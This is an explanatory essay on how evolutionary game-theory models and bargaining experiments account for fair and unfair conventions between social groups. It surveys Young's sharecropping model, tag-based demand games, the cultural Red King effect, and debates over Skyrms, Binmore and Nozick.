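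Young and Burke's own explanation is a model in which landowners care about their income and about using the same contract as their neighbours. In the long run, the probability of a particular pattern of contracts is proportional to

e^(β(*r* + γ*c*))

where *r* is the landowners' total income, *c* is the number of neighbouring pairs of farms with the same contract, γ is the importance of conformity, and β measures how reliably landowners choose the option they prefer.

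In one application of the model, farms in an imaginary state produce 85, 70 or 60 units on good, medium and poor soil. The north has a mix of good and medium farms, and the south has a mix of medium and poor ones. Tenants can earn 32 units elsewhere, and shares come in steps of 10%. Without conformity, tenants get 40% on good soil, 50% on medium and 60% on poor, or 34 to 36 units each.

With moderate conformity, most northern tenants get 50% and most southern tenants get 60%, whatever their soil. Stronger conformity makes each region more uniform but does not merge the two customs. Southern landowners can't offer 50%, because tenants on poor soil would earn only 30 units. Northern landowners would lose 7 or 8.5 units on each farm by offering 60%, whereas the mismatch between the regions affects only farms near the border.

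In this model, the population reaches the regional pattern from any starting point, so the Illinois data are better evidence for conformity than for the influence of historical accidents. Villages with similar land but different customs are stronger evidence for that influence. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, recount survey data on more than 300 Indian villages from Young's 1996 article. Almost everyone in a village used the same terms, but terms differed between villages, even those with similar soil, rainfall and farm sizes. *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts*, a companion to the Illinois study, reports that village studies in developing countries typically find the same pattern.

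This is what one would expect if early accidents had fixed each village's terms, although an unmeasured difference between the villages could produce the same pattern. Young acknowledges that surveys comparing places at a single time make it difficult to separate a norm from a hidden common cause. Telling them apart would require records of how each village's terms developed, including whether villages that started out alike later diverged.

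## How do unfair conventions arise between groups?

A sharecropping custom can give landowners and tenants different shares because everyone knows who is the landowner and who is the tenant. In the cake-dividing populations, people had no way to tell who should take the larger share, so unequal demands often clashed or left part of the cake unclaimed. People can use gender, race, caste or religion to tell who should take more. Modellers represent such categories with a tag, a visible marker of group membership on which players can condition their behaviour, even if it doesn't affect payoffs.

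### Adding a tag to the demand game

Suppose half of a large population is Blue and half is Green. Pairs divide ten units by each demanding 3, 5 or 7, and each person can demand different amounts from Blues and Greens. Within each group, people face the same game as a population without tags. Three conventions are stable between the groups: both demand 5, Blues demand 7 and Greens 3, or the reverse.

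If Blues demand 7 and Greens demand 3, a Green who asks for 5 gets nothing, and a Blue who asks for 5 gets 5 instead of 7, so nobody gains by changing alone. Every mixed pair uses all ten units. Without tags, the corresponding mixture of people who demand 3 and people who demand 7 gives everyone an average of only 3. Tags eliminate this waste, but Blues receive the whole gain and Greens still get 3.

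Tags also make that mixture unstable. Without tags, the mixture settles with four-sevenths of people demanding 7. If slightly more than four-sevenths of Blues demand 7 from Greens, Greens do better by demanding 3 than by demanding 7. As more Greens demand 3, Blues get more by demanding 7, and the two groups' demands move further apart. In the table, each group follows the discrete replicator rule and imitates only its own members. The figures are the percentages of each group who demand 3, 5 and 7 from the other group.

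| Generation | Blues | Greens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 / 10 / 50 | 50 / 10 / 40 |
| 1 | 37 / 9 / 54 | 52 / 9 / 39 |
| 3 | 28 / 7 / 65 | 63 / 6 / 31 |
| 5 | 14 / 5 / 81 | 85 / 2 / 13 |
| 10 | 0 / 1 / 98 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

The groups differ only in their starting mixes, in which slightly more Blues than Greens happen to demand 7. If they swapped starting mixes, Greens would end up with the larger share. The model contains no prejudice and no difference in skill, wealth or taste. Such conventions also emerge when people learn from their own experience instead of imitating their own group, as O'Connor (2022) notes in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*.

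### How a coincidence becomes a class system

The best-known model of this kind is in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000). It has 100 agents, half with a dark tag and half with a light one. Randomly paired agents divide a pie, each demanding 30%, 50% or 70% of it. Each agent remembers up to 20 recent demands by opponents with each tag. It makes the demand that would have earned the most against them, except that one time in five it picks at random.

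Runs with different random starting points led to different societies. In one, agents were close to equal division both within and between the groups after 150 periods. In another, after 225 periods, agents shared equally with their own type, but dark agents demanded 70% from light agents, who demanded only 30%. In a third, dark agents again took the larger share from light agents and shared equally among themselves, while light agents fought over their shares among themselves. Axtell and colleagues describe this as a divided underclass under a unified elite.

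The payoffs explain why such a class system lasts. A dark agent does better by demanding 50% instead of 70% only if more than two-sevenths of the light agents it remembers demanded 50%, which means at least six out of 20. If light agents depart from the convention only by mistake, well under 1% of dark agents will remember that many such demands at any one time, and those few will soon forget them.

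As in Young's model of landlords and tenants, equal division between the groups is stochastically stable, so it prevails in the very long run if mistakes are rare enough. But reaching it may take longer than a society lasts. Even with only ten agents of each type and a memory of ten demands, a change from class divisions to equality was so rare that Axtell and colleagues did not try to measure the average wait.

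Their runs show which outcomes are possible, but not how often each occurs. According to O'Connor, the groups in this model regularly reach the unequal conventions, but they reach equal division more often than either one. Unfairness becomes the most likely outcome only when further conditions are added to this basic model.

### Unequal rewards for equal work

An unequal share may be fair if the person who gets more also did more. Cochran and O'Connor's *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions* (2019) therefore distinguishes inequality, where one group gets more, from inequity, where equal contributions don't earn equal rewards.

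The game has two stages. Each player first decides whether to do a little, a moderate amount or a lot of work on a joint project, and keeps free time worth 6, 5 or 4 units respectively. The project succeeds if both do a moderate amount or if either does a lot. Success produces ten units, and each player then demands 4, 5 or 6 of them. If the demands total more than ten, the players keep only the value of their free time.

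Cochran and O'Connor started two groups from random mixes of strategies and applied the discrete replicator rule. In a second version, players could adjust their demands based on how much work their partner had done. The table shows how often each convention emerged.

| Convention between the groups | Fixed demands | Demands that depend on partner's work |
|---|---|---|
| Equal work, equal reward | 20.0% | 31.4% |
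| More work, more reward | 11.4% | 3.0% |
| Equal work, unequal reward | 16.6% | 4.3% |
| Unequal work, equal reward | 33.4% | 46.2% |
| More work, less reward | 18.6% | 5.8% |
| Other | 0% | 9.2% |

With fixed demands, only 31% of runs ended in one of the two equitable arrangements in the first two rows. One reason is that the game has more inequitable conventions than equitable ones. If arrangements that differ only in which group benefits are counted separately, there are nine stable conventions, and three are equitable. Choosing one of the nine at random would give an equitable result 33% of the time, which is close to what evolution produced.

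Letting people take their partner's work into account helped less than one might expect, since inequitable conventions still emerged in 56% of runs. In most of these, the groups received equal rewards but one worked harder. In the 9% of runs listed as "other", one group contained both hard workers and slackers, and the other group demanded less from the hard workers.

Changing the payoffs didn't make equity the usual outcome either. In the variations Cochran and O'Connor tried with fixed demands, equity never emerged more than 44% of the time. In a model with groups of agents who remembered past opponents, equity emerged in about half the runs, and larger populations reached equal work for equal reward more often.

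Removing the tags made a much bigger difference. In a single population, everyone did a moderate amount of work and demanded half in 60% of runs. In another 27%, everyone demanded half, but some worked harder than others. Without tags, people can't agree on who should do the extra work, so every pair can finish the project without wasted effort only if everyone does a moderate amount. With tags, a convention that Greens do more work is just as effective.

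### Why a fallback helps

In real societies, groups rarely bargain from equal positions. Modelers often represent power by giving one group a higher disagreement payoff. For example, a spouse who can afford to live alone loses less if the couple fail to agree on who does the housework.

Suppose Greens are equally likely to demand 3, 5 or 7. A Blue who demands 3 always gets it, one who demands 5 gets it two-thirds of the time, and one who demands 7 gets it a third of the time. The table shows a Blue's average payoff from each demand.

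| Blues' disagreement payoff | Demand 3 | Demand 5 | Demand 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.67 |

Demanding 7 earns Blues the least if they have no fallback, but with a fallback worth 2, demanding 3 earns them the least, so they abandon it first. Greens then meet more Blues who demand 5 or 7, which makes demanding 3 more attractive to Greens if they have no fallback. A fallback can therefore help Blues even if they never threaten anyone.

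Bruner and O'Connor (2016), in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, study this effect in academic research, where a failed project may barely affect a professor but ruin a student's career. They find that groups with higher disagreement payoffs are more likely to end up with the larger share. O'Connor explains in *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?* that the same is true of groups with more income from other sources. Groups with a better alternative to entering a bargain are less likely to end up with a poor share.

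None of these advantages guarantees the larger share, because the starting mix of strategies can still favour the weaker group. But a group that gets a larger share can use it to improve its fallback in later bargaining. When O'Connor added this feedback in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), one group always ended up with a lasting advantage, usually the group that had started with more power.

### How a few powerful members help a whole group

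Members of the same group differ in power. Women who earn at least as much as their husbands still tend to do more of the housework, which is hard to explain if each couple bargains only according to its own finances. LaCroix and O'Connor (2021), in *Power by Association*, suggest that people bring to each new bargain what they have learned from other members of their partner's group.

In one model, agents demand 4, 5 or 6 out of ten, and each makes the demand that would have earned the most against the opponents it remembers. Suppose an agent remembers one opponent who demanded 5 and three who demanded 6. With no fallback, demanding 4 would have earned 16 in total, demanding 5 would have earned 5, and demanding 6 would have earned nothing. With a fallback worth 4, the totals would have been 16, 17 and 16. The same experience therefore leads an agent with the fallback to demand 5 and an agent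 without it to demand 4.

LaCroix and O'Connor modeled a population of ten agents, split into two groups of five, and gave just one agent a fallback if bargaining failed. As the fallback's value rose, that agent's whole group became more likely to end up with the larger share. Members of the other group met the powerful agent often enough to learn to demand less, and they then demanded less from its weaker companions too. In larger populations, a single powerful agent mattered less, but a few together had a strong effect.

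People can learn to treat individuals differently, so LaCroix and O'Connor also gave agents a separate memory of each partner. With an unfamiliar partner, agents still relied partly on memories of others from that partner's group. Having powerful members therefore still helped the rest of a group, especially in large populations, where agents took longer to get to know one another. A convention can also override personal power, so that someone with a good fallback gets a smaller share than a partner with a worse one.

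### Why a smaller group may settle for less

A group's size can matter even if its members are as powerful as everyone else. In a population that is 10% Green and 90% Blue, Greens meet Blues in 90% of their encounters, while Blues meet Greens in only 10% of theirs. How they treat the other group therefore affects Greens' success much more than Blues'. Under the replicator dynamics, Greens adapt to Blues about nine times as fast as Blues adapt to Greens.

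The cultural Red King effect is the disadvantage a smaller group can suffer in bargaining because it adapts faster to the larger group than the larger group adapts to it. Learning quickly can lead a group to give in first. *The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor, 2017) compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer react, so the other has to swerve. The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann described a similar effect between cooperating species in 2003, and the philosopher Justin Bruner showed that group size could produce a similar effect within one society.

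Suppose people can demand only 4 or 6 out of 10, and half of each group initially demands 4. Demanding 4 always earns 4, while demanding 6 succeeds half the time and earns 3 on average, so both groups start to move towards 4. In the table, the minority adapts three times as often as the majority.

| Round | Minority demanding 4 | Majority demanding 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 57% |
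| 2 | 79% | 56% |
| 4 | 93% | 45% |
| 6 | over 99% | 29% |
| 10 | over 99% | 7% |

Demanding 6 yields a higher payoff than demanding 4 once more than two-thirds of the other group demand 4. The minority passes that threshold in the first round, so the majority begins to move back towards demanding 6. This gives the minority even more reason to demand 4. If both groups had adapted equally fast from this starting point, neither would have gained an advantage.

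The effect reverses if the low demand is low enough. With demands of 2 and 8, demanding 8 initially earns 4 on average, while demanding 2 earns only 2. Both groups start to move towards demanding 8, but the minority gets there first, and the majority learns to accept 2. When people can also demand 5, O'Connor finds that the minority gains the advantage if the low demand is below 3. Many of these models use demands of 3, 5 and 7, which are at this threshold, so a modeller could choose payoffs that favour either group.

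O'Connor argues that common conditions favour the majority. Poorer groups may avoid risky demands because they cannot afford to end up with nothing, and a small group that does so will learn to make low demands especially fast. Hostility on both sides can also harm the minority. Suppose that the possible demands are 2, 5 and 8, and that 70% of each group start by demanding 8 from outsiders, with the rest evenly split between 2 and 5. Demanding 2 earns the most (2, compared with 1.5 for demanding 5 and 1.2 for demanding 8), so the minority, which learns faster, is again the first to give in.

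The effect also depends on how people learn. Bruner found it under several learning rules besides the replicator dynamics, but not in a large population where people immediately switch to the best reply, because both groups then adapt at the same speed. It returns when people base their replies on a limited memory, since minority members gain experience of the majority faster than the majority does of them. A longer memory works in the opposite direction because it makes a group slower to change its demands, which is why the better-informed side did well in Young's model.

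People who keep getting less may stop bargaining with the other group. In an interview with Nautilus, O'Connor suggests that women and other underrepresented researchers who get less from collaborations might learn to avoid collaborating, or to work only with people like themselves.

### Testing the effect in the laboratory

In *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019) tested the prediction with 112 people in 14 sessions, ten online and four in a laboratory. In each session, software assigned six people to a majority and two to a minority. Participants were not told that there were groups. In each of 100 rounds, the software paired each minority member with a random majority member, so minority members played every round and majority members played about 33 each.

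Each player chose 4 or 6, as in the table above. Mohseni and colleagues left out the option of 5 because people tend to split evenly in laboratories, even if they don't elsewhere. Participants received $7, plus their average winnings in dollars from five randomly chosen rounds.

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of choices that were 4, last 20 rounds | 69% | 50% |
| Sessions in which this group chose 4 more often | 9 | 5 |
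| Sessions in which it did so by more than 25 percentage points | 7 | 1 |

The groups' averages differed by only two percentage points in the first 20 rounds, so the gap developed as people played. This fits the proposed mechanism better than a gap present from the start would.

The evidence is weak. The difference in the last 20 rounds was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but an experiment with only 14 sessions would miss an effect of this size 42% of the time. Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. Also, many majority members kept choosing 4 even when the minority usually chose 4 too, perhaps because they disliked taking more than their partner or didn't want to risk getting nothing. Because nobody could choose 5, the experiment tests who gets the larger share when an equal split is impossible, not whether a difference in group size would lead people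 to abandon equal shares.

### When disadvantages overlap

People belong to several groups at once. Suppose a quarter of a population belongs to one minority, a fifth belongs to another, and the two memberships are independent. Then 5% belong to both. If people treat this 5% as a distinct group, its members meet outsiders 19 times as often as outsiders meet them. For the first minority as a whole, the ratio is three to one. Where the cultural Red King effect favours majorities, belonging to both minorities could therefore be worse than belonging to just one.

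In *The emergence of intersectional disadvantage*, O'Connor, Bright and Bruner (2018) model people with more than one social identity, such as race and gender. They find that people who belong to both a small group and a less powerful one can expect significantly lower payoffs. Studying each category separately could miss this, because it would average these people with others who have only one disadvantage.

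### Categories that people cannot leave

All these conventions depend on people being unable to change groups. Suppose there are equal numbers of Blues and Greens. Two people from the same group split ten units equally, but when a Blue meets a Green, the Blue gets 7 and the Green gets 3. Blues earn 6 on average and Greens earn 4. A Green who could pass as Blue would gain an average of two units per encounter, so others would follow until everyone was Blue and earned 5.

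O'Connor reports that in models of this kind, studied by Popa and colleagues in 2021, unfair conventions could not last when people were free to change their tags. When one group had more power, however, its members gained by adopting tags that set them apart. Laws forbidding oppressed groups to dress like their rulers can have the same effect, because they keep people from making the groups harder to tell apart.

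Popa and colleagues also found that unfair conventions are less likely to evolve when it is harder to tell who belongs to which group. In the example above, suppose everyone has the same chance of mistaking a partner's colour. A Blue who demands 7 from someone who looks Green may be facing another Blue, or a Green who has mistaken the Blue for a fellow Green. Either is likely to demand at least 5, in which case neither player gets anything. Once people mistake more than one partner in six, Blues do better by demanding 5 from everyone.

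This gives a powerful group a reason to choose its categories carefully. Bright and colleagues, in *On the Stability of Racial Capitalism* (2022), find that powerful groups come to rely on markers that everyone can read easily and few people can alter. They think this is partly why race plays such a large part in oppression under capitalism. A society can shape its racial categories, including its rules about who belongs to which race, in ways that make inequality more stable. The models do not imply that race is a natural division.

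Some social categories may have started out useful to both groups. If a task requires two different jobs, a rule such as "women do one and men do the other" saves people from negotiating each time. O'Connor's 2019 models show how gender roles could spread for this reason. If one job brings greater benefits, the rule gives the group that does it a lasting advantage.

### What it would take to change an unfair convention

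A Green who demands 5 instead of 3 gets nothing as long as Blues keep demanding 7. Telling Greens that they deserve more doesn't change this, so O'Connor doubts that moral education or anti-bias training would achieve much on its own. Members of one group benefit from changing their demands only once enough members of the other group have changed theirs.

A Blue without a fallback does better by demanding 5 once more than two-sevenths of Greens demand 5 instead of 3, by the same calculation as for Young's landlords. The table compares this with the case where Blues moderate their demands first.

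| Disagreement payoffs | Greens who must demand 5 to change Blues' best reply | Blues who must demand 5 to change Greens' best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 29% | 60% |
| Blues 2, Greens 0 | 40% | 60% |
| Blues 0, Greens 2 | 29% | 33% |

Organised refusal by the disadvantaged requires fewer people than voluntary restraint by the advantaged, but those who refuse lose income until Blues respond. They are therefore more likely to succeed if they can coordinate, as the Chinese families who pledged to abandon foot binding did. O'Connor suggests that places where marginalised people can meet and organise would help. A fallback also helps, because a Green who refuses an unfair division loses only one unit if the fallback is worth 2, compared with three units without a fallback.

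This supports O'Connor's view that redistributing wealth and power would do more than only trying to change attitudes. Making categories less rigid might also help, but it can conflict with other reforms. For example, a government that stops recording race may find it harder to detect discrimination or compensate its victims.

Equality may not last once a society achieves it. In *Dynamics of Inequity*, O'Connor lists three conditions that together allow unfair conventions to emerge: people recognise social categories, treat others differently according to them, and learn. Since most societies meet all three, O'Connor sees equality as something people have to keep working at. The stability results are somewhat more encouraging, because equal division is also stable and, in the basic model, harder for random experiments to overturn than an unequal convention. Lasting differences in power can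 remove that advantage.

### Do the models leave out coercion and history?

Carole Pateman, in *The Sexual Contract* (1988), and Charles Mills, in *The Racial Contract* (1997), criticised traditional social contract theory for ignoring oppression. O'Connor thinks the models support their claim that actual social contracts are often unfair to whole groups, but acknowledges that the basic models do not describe what Mills had in mind. In those models, Blues and Greens bargain freely from equal positions, whereas Mills's racial contract is an agreement among white people that excludes everyone else, and its history includes conquest, slavery and murder.

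The basic models show that inequality between groups can arise without coercion, but they don't show that coercion was unimportant in any actual case. Axtell and colleagues say that class systems can also arise through coercion. The models also give a reason to doubt that accident alone explains some of the most widespread inequalities. If the groups were otherwise identical, each would be equally likely to gain the advantage. But Cochran and O'Connor cite evidence that women across cultures tend to do more total work to support their households than men. Independent accidents would have produced about as many societies with the opposite pattern, so something else must have favoured men.

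Adding power to the models answers part of the objection. John Nash suggested in 1953 that bargainers could use threats to lower each other's disagreement payoffs. *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling* (Amadae and Watts 2022) studies discrimination in the Hawk-Dove game, and O'Connor cites it as an example of how one group can end up always giving way. But the players in these models still bargain. To represent enslaved people, whose oppressors denied them any right to make demands, the models would need rules about who may bargain and who may own property.

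The models are more informative about what happens after coercion ends. Suppose Blues can punish any Green who fails to reach an agreement, which lowers the Greens' disagreement payoff to −5. At least 80% of Blues would then have to demand only 5 before a Green could expect to do as well by demanding 5 as by accepting 3. If a new law stops the punishment and raises the disagreement payoff to 0, this figure falls to 60%. But if almost every Blue continues to demand 7, each Green still does best by accepting 3.

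## Do the models explain human norms, and can they justify any?

The models give reasons to expect equal shares in some populations and unequal shares in others. Laboratory experiments show how people divide money when nobody has a better claim to it.

### Dividing money in the laboratory

In the experiment that Skyrms mentions, Nydegger and Owen's *Two-Person Bargaining* sat 60 male students across a table in pairs. Ten pairs had to agree on how to divide a dollar. Ten more did the same, except that one player could take at most 60 cents. The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to one player and 1 cent to the other. In every condition, players who failed to agree got nothing from the bargain.

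All 30 pairs split the money equally. When they divided chips, the player whose chips were worth more took 20 and the other took 40, so each earned 40 cents. Nydegger and Owen had predicted an even split of the chips, which would have paid 60 cents and 30 cents. Each pair gave up ten cents in total to avoid unequal earnings.

Replicator dynamics does not explain this choice. If the two kinds of player form separate populations, doubling every payoff in one of them also doubles its average payoff, so under the discrete rule the shares of its strategies change exactly as they would have without the doubling. The students compared their earnings with each other's, which players in the basic models never do.

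In *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1982) describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which anonymous bargainers sat at separate computer terminals, exchanged typed messages and divided a set of lottery tickets. Each player had their own prize, and a player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning it. Some players knew both prizes, and others knew only their own. The table shows the average share of the tickets received by the player with the smaller prize minus the other player's average share, in percentage points.

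| Prizes | Players knew both prizes (11 pairs) | Players knew only their own (8 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | 0 | 0 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 34.6 | −2.5 |

When the prizes were the same, every pair split the lottery tickets evenly. When the prizes differed and both players knew it, equal expected winnings required a gap of 50 percentage points between their shares of the tickets. The average gap was about 35 points, though it varied a lot between pairs. Players who didn't know each other's prizes split the tickets almost evenly, which suggests that people equalise whatever they can compare.

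O'Connor cites both experiments as evidence that people almost always make fair demands in the Nash demand game. But the players in both experiments could talk until they agreed, whereas players in the demand game must make their demands without knowing each other's. The experiments are good evidence that people favour equal shares, but they don't show how a population without such a norm would develop one.

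*On the Origin of Convention* (van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment that is closer to the models because it followed whole communities of subjects in a symmetric bargaining game. The subjects' behaviour roughly matched a dynamical model, and some communities settled on unequal divisions even though all their members started with the same endowments. This supports the evolutionary approach better than uniform equality would have, since the models predict that some populations will end up with unequal shares.

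Visible groups also seem to matter in the way the models suggest. Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin (1997), in another paper called *On the Origin of Convention*, found that conventions in a coordination game emerged most effectively when subjects belonged to two labelled populations.

People respond less to bargaining power than theory predicts. In an experiment reported in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), subjects first earned their disagreement payoffs, the amounts they would receive if they reached no deal. About a quarter of the time, one subject's disagreement payoff was more than half the cake, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. Subjects made too little use of strong positions, both in the demand game and in free bargaining. A model in which people simply learn which strategies earn the most will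 therefore tend to exaggerate the effect of a high disagreement payoff, at least in the short run.

### Offers in different societies

The usual offers of 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game come mostly from students in industrialised countries, and offers vary more elsewhere.

Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamalera of Indonesia. The Machiguenga, who depend little on people outside their families, almost never refused a low offer. The Lamalera hunt whales in large crews and have detailed rules for dividing the catch. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift in their societies puts the receiver in the giver's debt.

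Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and where working with non-relatives brought greater benefits. Henrich and colleagues (2010) studied a second set of societies in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* and again found higher offers where people bought more of their food. Followers of a world religion also offered more.

These differences make it unlikely that evolution has given everyone the same fixed habit of offering half. They fit models in which populations can reach different conventions, but early accidents alone wouldn't explain why offers rise with trade. The comparisons don't show whether people learn to share with strangers by trading in markets or whether people who already share with strangers find it easier to trade.

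### What would make a simple model an explanation?

Evolutionary psychologists usually propose a particular mental mechanism and test what it predicts. D'Arms and colleagues cite Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, who predicted and then confirmed that stepfathers are more likely than biological fathers to abuse a child, even when the stepfather has been in the home since the birth. Skyrms proposes no mechanism. D'Arms and colleagues accept that an explanation without one can work if many different causes would have produced the same behaviour, because the details then don't matter, but they ask that it be representative, robust and flexible.

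A model is representative if people often faced situations with the structure of the game while the behaviour was evolving. Divide-the-cake includes a referee who takes the cake away when the claims are too high, and everyday life has no obvious equivalent. D'Arms and colleagues suggest a looser reading in which food spoils while people argue over it, or a fight does more harm than the prize is worth. But people in those situations usually know each other and can choose whom to deal with, so the assumption of random encounters does not fit.

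They also suggest looking at other animals that divide prey, since equal sharing among social carnivores would support Skyrms. They found no studies on this, and offer only their impression, from a lifetime of watching nature documentaries, that lions share unequally.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that any of the usual games is representative. Natural selection can explain a species' sex ratio because its ancestors faced the problem of how many sons and daughters to have. Human ancestors had to divide food, but they are unlikely to have made simultaneous claims and lost everything if the claims exceeded the total, as players do in the demand game. They lived in small bands, so they would rarely have played a Prisoner's Dilemma with someone they would never meet again. In the ultimatum game, the proposer has no reputation to protect, which must have been just as rare. This objection is strongest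 against accounts based on genes. A norm that developed through imitation could be much more recent, and sharecroppers and landowners do face something like the demand game.

A result is robust if it holds for many starting points and many versions of the model. An explanation is flexible if different mechanisms could produce the behaviour and the same model can describe different processes, such as genetic evolution, imitation and deliberate choice. D'Arms and colleagues argue that Skyrms's account is less robust and less flexible than it seems, because it relies on players tending to meet others who make the same demand. That assumption is easier to defend for demands that people inherit or learn from their parents than for demands that they choose by calculation, so the result becomes less secure as the model is meant to cover more processes.

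Skyrms replies that he meant his claim modestly and had called the model only "the beginning of an explanation" of our concept of justice. He also proves that a population in which more than 70% demand half will reach equal shares under any rule of change that always makes the most successful strategy grow, not only under the replicator dynamics. This explains well why an established norm of equal shares would last among people who can't tell one another apart, but it explains much less about how the first 70% came to demand half.

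### Is demanding half the same as believing that half is fair?

Even a complete explanation of why people demand half might not explain their sense of justice. Barrett and colleagues object that Skyrms treats a sense of justice as dispositions to behave in certain ways. On that view, someone who demands half only because it benefits them has the same sense of justice as someone who would be ashamed to ask for more.

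Many people also think equal shares can be unjust, for example if one person did more of the work or needs the cake more. Utilitarians, followers of Rawls and libertarians all start from intuitions like these, and none of their theories always recommends an even split. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* similarly criticizes evolutionary models based on spite, learning mistakes, fixed neighbours or repeated offers. These models equate fairness with equality, so it is not known whether they can also explain why people think rewards should be proportional to contributions. The paper's own model produces proportional shares because players can leave a partner who offers less than they could get elsewhere.

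Barrett and colleagues suggest that demanding half may have nothing to do with ethics. A player might think, "The other player is just like me, so whatever I do, they will do too." Half is then the best demand, because it is the most they can both ask for. This confuses correlation with cause, since one player's demand doesn't affect the other's, but people make similar mistakes in other games. The explanation could account for demands that people make without communicating, but not for the students with poker chips, who could talk to their partners and agreed to take different numbers of chips.

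Feelings and judgements are better evidence of a moral belief than demands alone. D'Arms and colleagues point to Allan Gibbard's argument that evolutionary accounts of justice should explain the emotions surrounding it rather than particular principles. Drivers get angry with someone who drives on the wrong side of the road, but they don't think keeping left is fairer than keeping right. People who receive a third of a cake may feel cheated even when nobody has endangered them or broken a promise.

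Habits can shape these judgements. In *Focal points and bargaining* (1993), Binmore and others steered groups towards different divisions, which their members then tended to call fair. Subjects first learned to follow one of four bargaining solutions: Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, utilitarian or equal gains. After they had then played the demand game for an extended period, the typical subject chose almost exactly the demand that paid best, often to within a fraction of a penny.

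The result suggests that people can first adjust their behavior out of self-interest and then come to believe that the outcome is fair, though a few hours in a laboratory can't show how people form lifelong convictions. The result also makes such beliefs weaker evidence about justice. If people tend to describe whatever their group has settled on as fair, members of a group that has always received 3 units out of 10 may come to think they deserve 3.

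### Binmore's theory of fairness

According to the folk theorem, people who deal with one another indefinitely can sustain almost any efficient arrangement they might agree on. This explains how cooperation is possible, but people still need a way to choose among the many possible arrangements. Binmore (2006) argues that fairness norms evolved among our prehuman ancestors as a way of choosing one of these efficient equilibria.

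*Contractualist Moral Cognition* divides the argument into three claims. Only conventions that are equilibria can last. Cultural transmission and competition between groups favour the efficient ones. Fairness norms then determine which of the efficient conventions prevails.

Binmore thinks people make this choice with something like Rawls's original position, settling on the agreement they would reach if they expected their roles to be reassigned at random afterwards. Ślepowroński (2025), in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, recounts how this habit might have begun. Hunters who didn't know whose hunt would succeed gained by agreeing to share the catch. To see the benefit, they had to imagine themselves as both the lucky hunter and the unlucky one. Families were the first to use this kind of insurance. People later extended it to strangers, initially by mistake,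 and kept doing so because it worked.

In one of Binmore's examples, Adam and Eve choose one of ten places to meet. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. The table shows five of the places.

| Place | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Adam's gain | Eve's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 30 | 18 | 28 |
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | 30 | 20 |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 36 | 16 |
| 9 | 44 | 8 | 40 | 6 |

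Place 6 gives Adam and Eve equal gains, place 8 gives them the largest total, and place 7 is the Nash bargaining solution. But people need a common scale to compare Adam's gains with Eve's. Binmore says each culture supplies one by giving people weights, which he calls social indices.

These weights can change which place the egalitarian rule selects. Suppose people in a culture count each unit Adam gains as half as valuable as a unit Eve gains. At place 6, Adam's weighted gain is then 12 and Eve's is 24. Their weighted gains are closest at place 8, at 18 and 16, so the rule now selects that place. People in this culture would call the result equal, although Adam gets 40 and Eve gets 18.

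Binmore thinks that cultural evolution determines the weights and that existing power relations influence it. Rawls designed the original position to keep status from affecting the principles of justice, and critics object that Binmore's version allows status to affect them. The weights also make the theory hard to test. Unless someone can measure them independently, the theory can accommodate both the low offers of the Machiguenga and the high offers of the Lamalera if every society can have its own weights.

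Binmore cites hunter-gatherers as evidence that fairness has a biological basis, since groups in places as different as Greenland, the Kalahari and the Amazon share food and suppress differences in power. Ślepowroński replies that surviving hunter-gatherers mostly live in harsh environments, where they have little room to try other ways of life, and that their societies vary more than Binmore suggests. Hunter-gatherers also mock, ostracise and sometimes kill people who try to dominate. If equality needs that much enforcement, people may be just as disposed to form hierarchies.

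Binmore hopes that people will use the original position to reform whole societies. Ślepowroński finds this inconsistent, because Binmore repeatedly warns against applying the customs of small groups to large ones. Large societies also coordinate through prices, laws, leaders and status, and Binmore doesn't show that fairness would do better. Ślepowroński would use fairness for local matters, such as sharing a common resource, and leave other tasks to markets and central institutions. People would also need basic rights and the freedom to leave, or local ideas of fairness could entrench something like a caste system.

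The theory may even weaken the norms it explains. Cyril Hédoin argues that people who learn that their ideas of fairness reflect old power relations may no longer see why they should trust those ideas. Binmore can accept this, because he doesn't think any moral view has absolute authority. He offers advice of the form "if you want this kind of society, here is a way to get it". That may help people who already want a fairer society, but it gives those who are content with an unfair one no reason to change it.

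### Can a just process have an unjust result?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argues that justice depends on history. If people acquired their property justly and then transferred it justly, the resulting distribution is just, however unequal.

O'Connor argues that models of bargaining between groups count against this view. In the basic models, nobody threatens anyone or breaks an agreement, yet a small accident at the start can leave the Greens with 3 units and the Blues with 7. If the process is just, Nozick has to accept that the result is too. Mohseni and colleagues drew the same lesson from their laboratory test of minority disadvantage.

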